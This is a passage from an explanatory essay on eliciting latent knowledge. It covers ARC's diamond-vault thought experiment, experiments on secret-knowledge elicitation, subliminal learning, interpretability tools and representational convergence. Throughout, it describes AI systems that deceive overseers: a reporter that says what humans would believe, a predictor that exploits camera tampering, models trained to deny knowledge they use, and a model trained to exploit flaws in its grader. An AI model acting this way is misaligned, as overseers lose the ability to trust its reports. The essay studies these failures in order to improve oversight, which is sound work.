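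But the length of that dictionary depends on how different the two ontologies are. If the predictor has a variable for "diamond on the pedestal", the entry is a single line. If it tracks atoms, the entry has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond and which count as a pedestal. If it tracks the fields that make up the atoms, the entry is longer still. The human simulator doesn't need these entries, because it uses only the predicted video, the actions and a model of a person. Its length stays about the same however the predictor works, so it becomes the simpler reporter when the mismatch is large enough.

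Christiano and colleagues don't think a predictor is likely to reason about diamonds in terms of fields. An AI could also reason at a higher level than people do, for instance by forecasting politics from how ideas spread without representing any individual's beliefs. They worry most about a messy mismatch, in which parts of the predictor's reasoning correspond to nothing that a person would recognise as a concept.

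The argument therefore partly depends on whether concepts converge. If AI systems model the world with roughly human concepts, the dictionary is short and a preference for simplicity favours honest reporting. But convergence on everyday objects doesn't guarantee a short entry for every concept an overseer needs. A system could have a neat variable for diamonds but represent tampering only as scattered facts about wires, software and light.

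ARC considered several other ways to favour the direct translator. One of the more promising is to penalise computation, since a human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for every question, while a translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But in a predictor with 10¹³ variables, looking anything up might take a lot of computation, and the training questions might be so easy that simulating a person takes little.

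Developers could also reward the reporter for answering early. The predictor has to compute where the diamond is before it can compute the whole video, so an honest reporter could answer sooner than one that waits for the prediction of what the owner will see. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this as well. A skilled thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal anything. Once the camera is compromised, the predictor can predict that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be. A reporter rewarded for answering early could then say "safe" straight away.

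Even a reporter that translates the predictor's variables could translate them wrongly. A large predictor has so many variables that some combination unrelated to diamonds might match every labelled answer by chance.

### Inaccessible information

The same problem arises when a model predicts people. Christiano imagines a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Anyone can compare its predictions with what she says. The model will probably also represent some of her thoughts, because that helps it predict her. He calls a fact accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model trained on facts they can check would also report it correctly. What Alice will say tomorrow is accessible, and what she will say in a year may be too, if a model that has learned to forecast days can also forecast years. Her thoughts probably aren't accessible, because the model would need extra machinery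 to put them into words.

Her employer might try to train the model to describe her thoughts by rewarding descriptions that sound plausible and fit what she says. But the model could do just as well by predicting which description the employer would find most convincing. That is an accessible fact, so the model can predict it with abilities it already has. The human simulator is an example of this strategy.

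Christiano thinks this could put people who want good outcomes at a disadvantage. They need access to one particular quantity, which is how well people's lives are really going. An AI could be dangerous if any ambitious goal is accessible, such as increasing the number of paperclips in the world. A system pursuing that goal could use everything it knew, including facts people couldn't get it to report, while people who cared about human lives would have to rely on proxies.

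One commenter objected that there may be no single fact about what Alice is thinking. The objection seems right for some questions, and it is why ARC concentrates on plain facts such as whether a diamond has left a room. Even a full solution to the diamond problem would therefore cover only the factual part of a concept like consent.

### If the AI already represents the answer

The AI has the relevant knowledge in these cases, but people can't access it. ARC counts an answer as a failure only if the AI understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the AI represents the truth. The vault's owner and the AI therefore share the concept of a stolen diamond, or at least the AI could find a correct translation between their concepts. The unsolved problem is how to train the AI to use that concept or translation.

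A system might also fail to represent the tampering at all, like an observer in the two-camera example who tracks only what the cameras show. No reporter could then reveal the tampering, but the system would be less dangerous in one respect, since it couldn't plan a theft that relied on it.

AI assistants might help people understand more of what the predictor represents. If an attack exploits an obscure fact about transistors, assistants could discover and explain that fact, so people could label such attacks correctly. ARC objects that training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. In that case, people would understand less than the predictor represents unless developers used far more computing power for explanations than for predictions.

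This objection is strong against ARC's own target, which is a method that works in the worst case and adds little to the resources needed to build the system. It is weaker against a more modest use of assistants. A government deciding whether to hand over its power grid could reasonably put ten times as much effort into checking the plan as the AI put into making it. But competitors who skip the checks will move faster.

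People can also test reporters on cases whose true outcome they know. A trusted employee could operate the vault, try to fool colleagues watching the video, and then reveal what happened. In 50 staged thefts that fooled the colleagues, the human simulator would get all 50 wrong and the direct translator would get them right, so this test would distinguish the two reporters, which the 1,000 ordinary cases could not.

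Christiano and colleagues reply by describing a more sophisticated bad reporter. Suppose people could think of a hundred ways to attack the camera's software. If the employee uses attack 9, a watcher who thinks only of attacks 12, 17 and 90 will miss it. A reporter that simulates an ideally thorough person, who checks for all hundred, passes every staged test. It fails only when the AI uses an attack that nobody would have thought of. Better tests rule out the cruder reporters, but the more sophisticated ones still fail in the cases furthest beyond human knowledge. This is progress, since many practical dangers will involve tricks that somebody could have thought of, but it doesn't solve the problem ARC set.

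### Experiments with known answers

Researchers have run tests of this kind on language models, and some early results were encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026), a paper about training a second persona inside a model to report on what the model represents, cites earlier work on "quirky" models. It reports that simple formulas applied to these models' internal activity recovered correct answers even when the models' own answers were wrong.

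Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but said it had no information about the user's gender. Another followed a coded instruction that it would not reveal, and a third gave hints about a secret word. The researchers tested whether various techniques helped a smaller auditor model guess the secret.

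When the auditor asked directly, the best techniques used only the model's input and output text, and they extracted the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. Reading the model's internal activity also helped, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activity at that moment may contain little trace of the secret. The secret word was much harder to extract, and most techniques barely helped unless the researchers combined them.

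These models are an easy test, as Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge. A single round of training had given the models their secrets, and a patient questioner might have uncovered them in ordinary conversation. The auditor also knew what kind of secret to look for, and each secret was a familiar human concept. An overseer who doesn't know that a new kind of tampering exists has to work out what to look for before checking for it.

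*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses more realistic secrets, facts that models already withhold because of censorship. It scores how honest the models' replies are and how many known facts they mention, in single replies and over ten attempts. The list of facts came from another model, GPT-4.1-mini, so this test too is possible only because the answers are available elsewhere.

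*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of ARC's original strategy. It studies methods that either learn from easy questions with known answers or use no labels and rely on patterns, such as the fact that a statement and its denial can't both be true. Many of these methods had done well on standard tests. Canavan and colleagues suspected that those tests were too tidy, so they built messier ones and ran them on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

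In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a maths problem from two candidates. When the researchers added a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and changing its tense made a difference of less than 2. The methods seem to have picked up whichever feature was most prominent in the model's representation, and the character's opinion was more prominent than punctuation. This behaviour is close to that of the human simulator, which reports what somebody would believe instead of what is true.

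A test with political statements gave a similar result. Almost every method gave answers that matched a statement's political leaning better than its truth, even when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

The researchers also tried the methods on sequences of computer commands, a few of which were malicious. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, as they would be in most real systems, only one method scored above 0.75. It was trained on easy questions about which of two numbers is larger, and it scored 0.87 with the larger model but 0.67 with the smaller one. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no agreed answer, as about maths.

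Combining methods helped in some cases, but no combination was reliable. Both models were well behind the frontier by 2026, and Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that retrain the whole model, so better techniques may exist. Their results show that a method can easily look reliable on a standard test and then fail when something other than the truth is more prominent. The researchers also warn that in a real application, such as catching an AI that breaks the law in ways people wouldn't notice, nobody would have the correct answers, so the failure could go unnoticed.

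*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on examples of oversight that range from poor to good and telling it the quality of each. Developers would then ask it to behave as if its overseer were ideal. The training might teach the model that better oversight means more truthful answers. But the training data by definition contains no ideal overseer, so the model could instead learn to satisfy the most careful overseer in the data.

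### Finding gliders

All these tests judge a reporter by its answers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also looked for a way to identify what a question is about by looking inside the predictor. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the idea with a simple artificial world.

The Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell right and one cell down.

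Some scientists who know none of this have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires when its own cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. The scientists find that it happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They guess that some object travels from A to B and call it a glider. They have never seen one, so for them the glider is a latent variable.

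They then train a model to imitate the sensor readings. Suppose the model does this by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and running the rules for 1,000 steps. To find the glider in the model, ARC looks for an explanation of the correlation between the sensors. Treating the cells as independent gives no reason for the sensors to agree. A better explanation is that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance, with a probability of about 0.004% at any one place. The glider then crosses empty space, reaches A, and arrives at B 100 steps later. This explanation predicts the pattern on about 0.004% of steps. That is less than half the true rate, partly because it ignores gliders that form later, but 40 times the rate expected from coincidence.

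The explanation can now serve as a glider detector, so nobody has to recognise the glider's five cells. When A and B fire 100 steps apart, a program checks whether the events in the explanation took place in the model. If one glider hit A and a different one hit B, those events didn't take place, and the program doesn't count the pattern as a glider. In the vault, the usual explanation for a video of a diamond involves light reflecting off a diamond. If the AI predicts the same video because of a picture in front of the lens, that explanation doesn't apply, and the system should raise an alarm.

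This would help with rare tampering, which the translation theorem gives little weight. The diamond and a picture of it can produce identical videos, but through different mechanisms, no matter how rarely the picture is used.

The detector is too strict in its simplest form. In the Game of Life, patterns called glider guns produce a steady stream of gliders. A glider from a gun is real, but it didn't form by chance at the start, so the explanation doesn't cover it. A vault detector with the same fault would raise a false alarm whenever the AI protected the diamond in a new way. ARC would therefore like to identify the latest common cause of the two readings, which is the glider passing A on its way to B, and ignore how the glider formed.

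It proposes searching for an explanation that accounts for why the two sensors usually fire together and why each fired on the new occasion, but not for the connection between the two firings on that occasion. If such an explanation exists, the sensors may have fired for separate reasons. If a single glider set off both, the hope is that no such explanation can be found.

Much of this is speculative. A correlation is normally a feature of many cases, and it isn't clear in general what it means for one to hold in a single case. Explanations can also be too easy to restrict. Every new case has some rare feature, so if the explanation for ordinary cases could exclude cases with that feature, every new case would look suspicious. ARC thinks it may be able to rule out such exclusions but has not shown how. A grid with three rules is also far simpler than a network with trillions of parameters.

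### ARC's programme in 2026

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since put most of its effort into an earlier step, finding explanations for what neural networks do. Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, pointed to a former colleague's series on the difficulties of both finding explanations and using them to detect anomalies. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), anomaly detection of the kind the vault needs is "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has stated the problem as a precise mathematical conjecture.

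ARC is now working on what it calls mechanistic estimates, which predict a network's average behaviour from its internal structure, without assuming that it will behave on new inputs as it did on the ones people tried. That assumption fails in the vault, where 1,000 correct answers are no evidence about the next ten. For simple networks with random weights, ARC has a method that is more efficient than running them on sample inputs. Trained networks are harder because training gives them structure the method must account for. Most cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone studying its code would learn nothing beyond what it outputs. ARC therefore plans to watch networks as they train and record each new structure as it forms.

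Christiano returned as ARC's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He still believes explanations would let developers train AI systems on the causes of what people observe, as in the glider example, but ARC has spent little time on this recently.

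Christiano doesn't think anyone else has a dependable solution either. In an interview published in November 2026, he said he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

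## Do current AI systems use concepts that people lack?

ARC's worst case is a predictor whose variables match nothing a person would recognise. There is some evidence about whether today's systems have such variables, but it is easy to misread because "the AI sees something we can't" can describe three different findings. The system may use a signal that people cannot sense without instruments, such as infrared light. It may use a concept that people have no word for but could learn from examples. Or it may use a concept that nobody could grasp, however long they studied it. Only in the last case would people have to judge the system's reasoning entirely by its results.

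### Recorded race in X-rays

The best-known medical case is *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy et al., 2021; journal version Gichoya et al., 2022), in which researchers trained image models to infer patients' recorded race from X-rays and other scans. The models did this accurately, although radiologists know of no sign of race to look for in such images. The models still did well when the researchers filtered out so much detail that a person could no longer tell the picture was an X-ray.

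The models predict race, a familiar category that anyone can check against the patient's record, but people can't see the signal the models use. The filtering experiments suggest that this signal is spread across the image and does not come from one bone or organ. Later research found that it may come partly from how hospitals take and process the images, because a model's predictions of race change with properties such as contrast and how tightly the image is cropped around the chest. People can name and measure those properties once they know to look for them. The models therefore detect a signal that people can't see unaided, but this gives no reason to think that they have a new concept.

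Oversight is still a problem, because a model trained to detect pneumonia from X-rays could use race as a shortcut if diagnoses in its training data differed between racial groups, and a doctor looking at the same X-ray would not notice. The hospital could find out by comparing the model's errors across racial groups, but only if somebody suspected that race might matter.

### Image features too faint to see

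Ordinary photographs also contain useful patterns that people don't see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that image classifiers rely partly on "non-robust features", which predict the correct label very well but are brittle and incomprehensible to people.

For evidence, they altered photographs very slightly until a classifier got them wrong, so that a picture of a dog might be classified as "cat" while still looking like a dog to any person. They labelled that picture "cat" and trained a new classifier on a large set of pictures altered and labelled in this way. In one version of the set, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) explains, only the non-robust features predicted the labels. The new classifier still learned to recognise unaltered photographs, so the invisible changes must have contained something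 that real pictures of cats also contain.

A pattern in an image can be too faint for people to see but still useful to a program. A small colour photograph consists of about 150,000 numbers. Suppose a pattern shifts each number by 1% of its random variation, which is far too little to see. A program that encodes the pattern can add up the shifts. Over n numbers, the total shift grows in proportion to n, but independent random variations partly cancel, so their total grows only as √n. The ratio of the total shift to the total random variation is therefore 0.01 × √150,000, or almost 4, which is enough to detect the pattern reliably.

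Later papers disagreed about what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are entangled with things people recognise. A classifier might respond to a small but highly predictive part of an animal, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can alter without changing the animal's overall appearance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in the way natural ones are, arguing that if they were, a system should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* adds that some attacks use no feature of the data and instead exploit a weakness in one particular set of weights.

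Some non-robust features would therefore get a familiar name, such as "trace of whiskers", once somebody isolated them. For the others, a computer can magnify the change to an image until it is visible, but the result often looks like coloured static. People can still measure how well the static predicts the label on new photographs, so they could learn that the pattern works without knowing what it is. That makes these features the first candidates for concepts people have no word for. People may still be able to grasp them. A weighted sum of 150,000 numbers is too long to memorise, but it is a very simple kind of rule, and a program can apply it for anyone who wants to check.

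### A preference passed on through numbers

People can't see the signal in the X-rays and photographs, but in an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025, they could read every character of the data and still couldn't tell how it would affect a model trained on it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a language model, the "teacher", to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They train a second model, the "student", on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says "cat".

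The effect, known as subliminal learning, is much stronger if the teacher and student start out as the same model. A simplified version of the theory explains why. Let θ be the weights that both models start from, and let Δ be a small change to θ that makes the teacher love cats. Let J be the matrix that records how much each weight affects each output when the model is continuing a list of numbers. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

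Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The step therefore can't point away from the teacher's change and normally points partly towards it, even though every example is about numbers. If the student started from different weights, adding Δ to them might have no effect related to cats.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much of their starting point two models need to share for one, the student, to pick up a preference from numbers the other generated. They used versions of Pythia, a small language model, that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, or both. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

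| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A common starting point is therefore not necessary, but without one the effect is usually tiny. Larger models show the same gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two student models learned from the same million lists, all written by a Qwen model that had been told to love cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while the Llama student did so in a few percent.

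Tang and colleagues also isolated part of the signal. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists. They then took lists from a model with no preference and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts, which destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers. In the Pythia models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In the OLMo models, they produced 5% to 36%. When earlier researchers tried similar manipulations on chat models, the effect mostly disappeared.

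When number counts carry the preference, anyone could measure and describe the signal, such as "writes 382 slightly too often". But studying cats wouldn't reveal why 382 is connected to them, because the connection exists only in the weights of models with a common history. This makes it a poor example of an alien concept, since it doesn't summarise anything in the world that people have failed to notice, and the preference it transmits is easy to understand. It does show that shared origins can give two AI systems associations that people lack, even when the world's structure doesn't favour those associations.

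People can check for a transmitted preference by questioning the student, but they have to ask the right question in the right setting. Nief and colleagues trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with a standing instruction that called the student ChatGPT. In one set of runs, the student answered "wolf" 97.9% of the time under the same instruction, but 0.9% of the time under an instruction that called it Qwen. They concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that adjusts a model through a small add-on, and that it disappears when developers retrain all the weights. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect after retraining all the weights of a Pythia model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can also pick up preferences similar to the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's favourite colour could miss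 a student that had picked up a preference for a related colour instead.

Steering vectors offer another possible way to check data for a hidden preference before training on it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to make it display some trait. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), adding the vector for a trait makes a model better at predicting text that the same model wrote while displaying that trait, and helps less with text from other models. A developer could test whether the vector for a preference helps predict the data, but they would need a copy of the model that wrote it and would have to guess which preference to look for.

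### Features in biological models

If AI systems have useful concepts that people lack, biology is a likely place to find them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A model trained to fill in missing letters across millions of proteins has processed far more strings than any biologist could read. People can observe the same letters, so anything new the model has learned would be a new concept rather than a signal hidden from them.

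Researchers look for such concepts with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. They then compare where each feature is active with databases in which biologists have marked things like binding sites, the parts of a protein that attach to other molecules. A good match is evidence for convergence, because it shows that the model learned a human concept that nobody taught it.

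A feature that matches nothing in the database is much harder to interpret. It might represent unknown biology, a known structure that nobody has entered for that protein, or an accident of the training data, such as a large number of sequences from closely related bacteria. We therefore can't use the share of features that match a database to work out how many of the rest are new concepts. Biologists have to check each one, usually in a laboratory.

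Some researchers are trying to turn a model's features into medical knowledge. In January 2026, the company Goodfire published work on using interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease, so if such a search succeeded, doctors could test new patients for the sign without the model, and people would have learned a concept they lacked. But a search for biomarkers can only find patterns that people can measure and describe.

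### What single neurons respond to

The cases so far are individual discoveries, and they give little idea of how much of a typical model people could recognise. The most optimistic estimate comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, who works at Goodfire. Each neuron in a network computes a single number from the activity of earlier neurons. Cammarata argues that most researchers were mostly wrong to think, for years, that networks ran short of neurons and packed unrelated concepts into the same one.

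His preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the numbers depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron that responds mainly to the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

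One of Cammarata's examples comes close to a concept people had no word for. A neuron in an old image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took this as proof that the network had combined two unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it ignores a dobermann's face and a snail's shell. No single English word covers cats, cars and flames with that outline, but people can learn the category from half a dozen pictures and then predict which other images the neuron will respond to.

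This should make us slow to conclude that people can't understand a feature just because nobody has yet. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. After using newer AI tools, he thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The neurons were the same, but his standard of success had changed, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% do not measure the same thing.

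Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. He also doubts that labels for individual neurons would provide a guarantee about the whole model. A neuron for pointed objects could have a completely different role when it is active with one for socks. A thousand neurons can form almost half a million pairs, plus all the larger combinations, so a model could represent something no person has thought of using neurons that are each easy to name, just as a sentence can express a new idea in old words. Cammarata's audit therefore makes it less likely that a model's basic concepts are alien, but it is weaker evidence about how the model uses them.

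### Turning internal activity into text

If meaning lies in combinations, it may be more useful to describe a model's whole internal state than to label its parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), using two modified copies of the model. The first copy receives the list of numbers that makes up the model's state at one word of a text, and describes it in ordinary English. The second copy reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original numbers.

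If h is the original state, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average state, they score the pair by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

The trained systems' descriptions score 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 means a description contains no information and 1 means it is perfect. The two copies might have achieved this with a private code, such as using sentence order to encode numbers. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so much of what the reconstruction recovers depends on the ordinary meaning of the words.

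This is some of the best evidence that people could follow what goes on inside current models, but the descriptions leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. The rest may be noise, detail that a longer description would cover, or something that can't be put into words. The paper raises this last possibility when discussing why one test improved so little with training. Variance is also a poor measure of importance. For example, a variable recording whether somebody had tampered with a camera might make up 0.1% of a model's activity, and a description could omit it and still score 0.8.

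The descriptions are also often wrong. When the text was about the historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description claimed that it mentioned a particular set of annals, which it did not. Further training did not reduce such false claims. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Researchers learned this by comparing the descriptions with the text given to the model, but they have no such text to check against when a description is about the model's own reasoning.

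Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity showed signs that the model represented its task as a test 26% of the time on a well-known set of programming problems, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations with users. Nobody can directly observe whether the model takes a task for a test, but the descriptions can be checked indirectly. If they track it, making a test more realistic should reduce the signs. Across 11 tests, the signs became rarer or stayed the same. Scientists often use this kind of check to gain confidence in an instrument that measures something they can't see. The results support comparisons between situations but do not show that any single description is true.

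In a harder trial, an AI auditor had to work out the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The motive was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored the model's answers. Without access to the model's training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them. Features from a sparse autoencoder revealed separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The descriptions could express that idea because they were free text and weren't limited to a fixed list of features.

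Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of how models work, built up from interpretable parts. It now concentrates on safety work that could become useful within about 18 months, as Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. This safety work has also become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from full explanation a year earlier, as it reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

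### Features that are easy to find

None of these cases shows a concept that people could not grasp, but this is weaker evidence that no such concepts exist because almost every method described here is better at finding concepts that people can name. Biologists score features against databases of known structures. An auditor counts a neuron as understood when somebody can describe what it does. The natural language autoencoder starts its training on another AI model's summaries of text, written in a language that people invented for human purposes. The search for AlphaZero's new chess ideas discarded anything that a weaker version of the program could not learn.

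The size of this bias is unknown. If a model had 1,000 concepts, 900 of them easy to name, and a method found 90% of the easy ones but only 10% of the others, it would find 810 easy ones and 10 others. Researchers would conclude that about 99% of the model's concepts were easy to name, when the true figure was 90%.

A fairer test would use features whose removal changes what a model does, because other features pose little threat to oversight even if nobody can grasp them. Researchers would choose among these features without regard to whether anyone can describe them. Volunteers would study examples of when each feature was active and then predict its activity in new cases, with as much practice and as many tools as they liked. A small computer program would learn from the same examples. If people matched the program, they would have learned the concept, whether or not it had a name. If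 the program predicted a feature well and people still could not after months of practice, that would be the first good evidence of a concept that people cannot learn.

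## Do measured similarities between people and AI systems cover the concepts that matter?

Testing each feature separately would take a very long time in a model with millions of them. It is quicker to compare two whole systems by checking whether they arrange the same examples in the same way. Such comparisons have produced the best-known evidence that AI systems converge, and several research groups examined that evidence closely in 2026.

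### How to compare two representations

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. The 40th number in one network's list doesn't correspond to the 40th in another's, but researchers can compare the distances between representations within each network. For example, two networks are similar in this respect if both represent a van as closer to a bus than to a tomato.

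One common measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each item i, let A(i) be the k items closest to it in one network and B(i) the k items closest to it in the other. The score is the average over all items of

|A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

the fraction of neighbours that the two networks share.

Suppose a collection consists of a red sports car, a van, a bus, a fire engine and a tomato, each with a photograph and a caption. With k = 2, an image model might place the sports car nearest to the van and the fire engine, because the fire engine is also red. A language model given only the captions might place it nearest to the van and the bus. The two models share one neighbour out of two, so the score for the sports car is 0.5. That is no better than chance in such a small collection, because neighbours picked at random from the four other items would also score 0.5 on average. With 10 neighbours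 and 1,024 items, the chance level drops to about 0.01.

Other measures use the distances themselves. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of items in each system and correlates the two lists. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also uses all the pairs, but gives most weight to the main ways in which the items vary. Researchers can also compare people with a network by asking people to rate the items and calculating distances from the ratings.

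### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks also represented images more similarly. They also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. Better language models represented the captions more like the vision models represented the images, although they had learned only from text. The highest nearest-neighbour similarity score was 0.16, about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

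Their theoretical argument imagines a world made up of separate events. Every sensor records each event in its own way and never confuses two different events. Two photographs then occur close together in time exactly as often as the two matching sentences do. Some common training methods make the similarity between two items a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. These probabilities are the same for photographs and sentences, so the image model and the language model end up with the same similarities.

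The argument depends mostly on its assumption that no sensor loses any information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that this assumption is why the probabilities match across all kinds of data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors do lose information. Touch reveals an object's shape but not its colour, and it is hard to see how a photograph could express a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which agreement between two models is limited by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. This hypothesis, a form of conditional convergence, predicts that more detailed captions should bring language models closer to vision models, and in a preliminary test they did.

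Consent and honesty, like freedom of speech, are harder to see in an image than the shape of an object. A photograph can show somebody signing a form, but not what they understood. Agreement between image models and language models is therefore mainly evidence that they represent objects and scenes similarly.

### Stricter tests in 2026

Two unrelated networks can get a high CKA score just because they are large. When the networks represent each example with many numbers and there are few examples, chance similarities don't average out. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck.

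Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both problems. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, found the best score again, and repeated this many times. If s is the real score and τ is the score that shuffled captions exceed only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. If τ were 0.35, for example, a CKA of 0.40 would shrink to about 0.08.

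Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout.

That conclusion may mix up two differences. Nearest-neighbour scores compare small neighbourhoods and ignore distances, while CKA compares the overall layout and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the overall layout in a way that also ignores distances. It joins all of a model's items with the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links that two models share. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance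 would explain, and more capable models generally shared more, so the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

They then gave less credit for a shared link if its length differed between the models. If the lengths are d₁ and d₂, the credit is exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / t), so a smaller t lowers the credit for any given mismatch.

| t | Credit if the lengths differ by 10% | Nearest-neighbour agreement that remains | Overall agreement that remains |
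|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.007% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Part of this fall is inevitable, because the strictest rule in the table gives almost no credit when two distances differ by 10%. The figures are roughly what we would expect if the models typically disagreed about a distance by 10% to 20%, which seems small. More importantly, better models no longer agreed much more than weaker ones under the stricter rules. If models were converging on exact distances, the better ones should still have agreed more.

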